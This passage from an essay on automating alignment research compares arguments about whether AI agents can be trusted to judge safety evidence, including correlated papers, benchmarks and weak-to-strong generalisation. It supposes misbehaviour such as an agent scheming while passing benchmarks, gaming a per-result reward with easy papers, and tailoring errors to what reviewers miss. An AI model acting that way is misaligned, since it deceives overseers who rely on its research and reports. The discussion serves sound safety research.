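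These results could matter to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot next month, because a large fall in deception under pressure is a good reason to prefer one version of a model to another. The objection is stronger for a future system that behaves well on every known benchmark but might still be scheming.

### Ten correct papers and one wrong assessment

Bowkis and colleagues, who also work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they cannot define what a bus looks like. The dangerous tasks are those that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues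 call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", and three of them directly concern importance.

The first is judging what a proxy result implies. Researchers cannot measure the alignment of a very advanced system directly, so they run honesty tests, examine a model's internal workings, or study small models they have deliberately made misaligned. Someone then has to decide how much evidence the result provides about the real system. In the honesty test example, this means deciding whether 10% or 95% of unsafe systems would pass.

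The second is combining evidence whose errors are connected. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new agent is not scheming, but all rest on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. A reviewer who starts from even odds and treats the papers as independent multiplies the odds by 3 ten times and gets 59,049 to 1 against scheming.

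Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence either way and the odds are still even. The probability of scheming is then about

0.9 × 1/59,050 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05,

or one in 20, roughly 3,000 times higher than the reviewer thought. Nothing need be wrong with any of the papers. Each could report its experiment accurately and state its assumptions, and each could replicate.

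The third task is deciding which research deserves effort. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would leave the probability of scheming at almost exactly 5%. A study that tested the theory itself, and reduced the chance that it is wrong from 10% to 1%, would lower that probability to about 0.5%. An automated researcher rewarded for each result that passes a check would get the same reward for the eleventh paper as for the test of the theory, and would probably find the paper easier to produce. People may not judge this reliably either, since the experienced researchers in the *TASTE* study often disagreed about which safety proposals were better.

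Human researchers make all these mistakes too. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and gave it up only after experiments and a better theory showed they were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has progressed despite such mistakes because later work usually exposes them. With alignment, they worry that developers might deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

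They also expect mistakes in AI-generated research to be harder to find. An agent trained to win reviewers' approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Copies of one model are likely to share its errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers. Agents also produce a great deal to review. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, which would take one person 40 working weeks to review at an hour each.

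A developer could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most. This would make the evidence easier to combine, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the developer would then be trusting the agent's judgement of importance. If the agent accepted the shared theory, it might well leave out the one paper that questioned it.

The argument shows how an assessment could go wrong but includes no estimate of how often that would happen. The argument is less worrying if safety turns out to depend on a few decisive experiments, since there would be fewer connections between results to misjudge. Still, it shows why checking each result separately would not be enough.

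### Can a benchmark replace a fallible judge?

In their August report, Chen and colleagues reply to Bowkis and colleagues that their own kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

This answers one part of the objection well. A reviewer can use the trained model's score to check whether a new training method improved the measured behaviour, so an agent gains nothing from convincing but mistaken arguments. Testing on the hidden benchmarks and larger models also makes it less likely that a method works only on the tests the agents were trying to pass.

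The reply leaves human judgement in the other parts. People decided which ten problems to study and which benchmarks measured them, and language models graded some of the answers. Someone must still decide what a lower deception score on these tests implies about a more capable system in an untested situation.

Chen and colleagues largely accept this. The later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a narrower title and no longer describes the benchmark as objective. It refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment". It also says that the evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour after deployment, and the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

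Chen and colleagues are especially concerned about problems with no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations, and building software that could turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Both would let agents work on more problems. But the predictive model would learn from failures that people eventually noticed, so it might be least useful for a kind that had escaped notice in every generation.

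Benchmarks could also mislead developers. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) considers a case in which developers are better at reasoning about which training methods produce aligned systems than at measuring alignment. Optimising for their best measures might then give a worse result than following their best guess about how to train the system. This is Goodhart's law again, and the scores would make the worse result look like progress.

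### Can checkable research help with the rest?

Carlsmith's reply is more ambitious, because he tries to improve the judgement that Bowkis and colleagues distrust. He divides research by how people evaluate it. In some work, the main question is whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, researchers also have to interpret experiments and decide which to run next, but they can test their interpretations with more experiments. Conceptual research has no experiments or formal proofs, so people can only evaluate it by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith considers humanity's record in such areas, including philosophy and futurism, much weaker.

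Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating that part. Developers could then use large numbers of automated researchers to improve evaluation of the rest. For example, they could test whether AI assistants help people find mistakes in difficult research, or develop better ways to examine a model's internal workings.

Researchers could also study how an agent's abilities extend from tasks that people can evaluate to tasks that they cannot. If people can mark physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third, researchers could train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success would be some evidence that the model can be trusted at the third. The weak-to-strong study is an example of this research, and Anthropic hopes that better methods will eventually help train agents to judge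 fuzzier work.

Carlsmith wants agents that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. These agents could then work with people on the harder problems. This is a more modest aim than checking the work of a superintelligence. He also expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation, because they will need it to automate other sciences.

The standards "good research" and "research that looks good to people" may give the same answers at the first two levels and different ones at the third. An agent that had learned the second standard would pass every test that people could mark. Extending a method to new tasks can also be uncertain. In the April results, one method that worked on chat and mathematics made the student worse on code, and people could detect this only because they had the correct answers for the code.

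Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would learn to design better ones. If the existing tests do not measure honesty reliably, the agent will have learned to predict a faulty measure. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that dividing a safety assessment into smaller questions will be enough. Some of those questions would still require difficult judgement, such as how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about the new agent. Errors in the answers would also be correlated, and there is no good existing method for combining such answers.

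AI reviewers can help with part of this. If a reviewer reports that ten papers share an untested assumption, a person can usually confirm it by reading the papers, but there may be no comparable way to check a report that nothing important is missing.

The expected commercial effort on evaluation may also help less than Carlsmith hopes. A company that automates programming badly will eventually notice that its software doesn't work, so it can make progress without learning how to judge work that is never tested directly. Carlsmith acknowledges that mistakes in other fields may matter less, and that the other sciences might be automated too late to help.

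Carlsmith's proposal answers the claim that human judgement must stay as flawed as it is now. Researchers can measure whether a new method improves people's judgement on questions with known answers, and AI agents could run many such experiments. Bowkis and colleagues consider it unsolved whether the improvement extends to questions without known answers. Carlsmith also accepts that combining the evidence into an accurate risk assessment is partly conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that building human-level automated researchers will not require major ideas that nobody can test.

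Automation could also free people for this kind of work. Wen and colleagues point out that the hours researchers spend on well-specified problems leave less time for vaguer and riskier ones. If agents handled the well-specified problems, people could spend more time testing shared assumptions and choosing what to measure, unless reviewing the agents' output used up the time saved.

Cotton-Barratt counts choosing what to measure as conceptual work, which is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. Running alignment experiments takes nearly the same abilities as running experiments to make AI more capable, so Cotton-Barratt expects that part to be automated without special effort. If so, people preparing for this automation would do better to work on specifying what the AI agents should measure.
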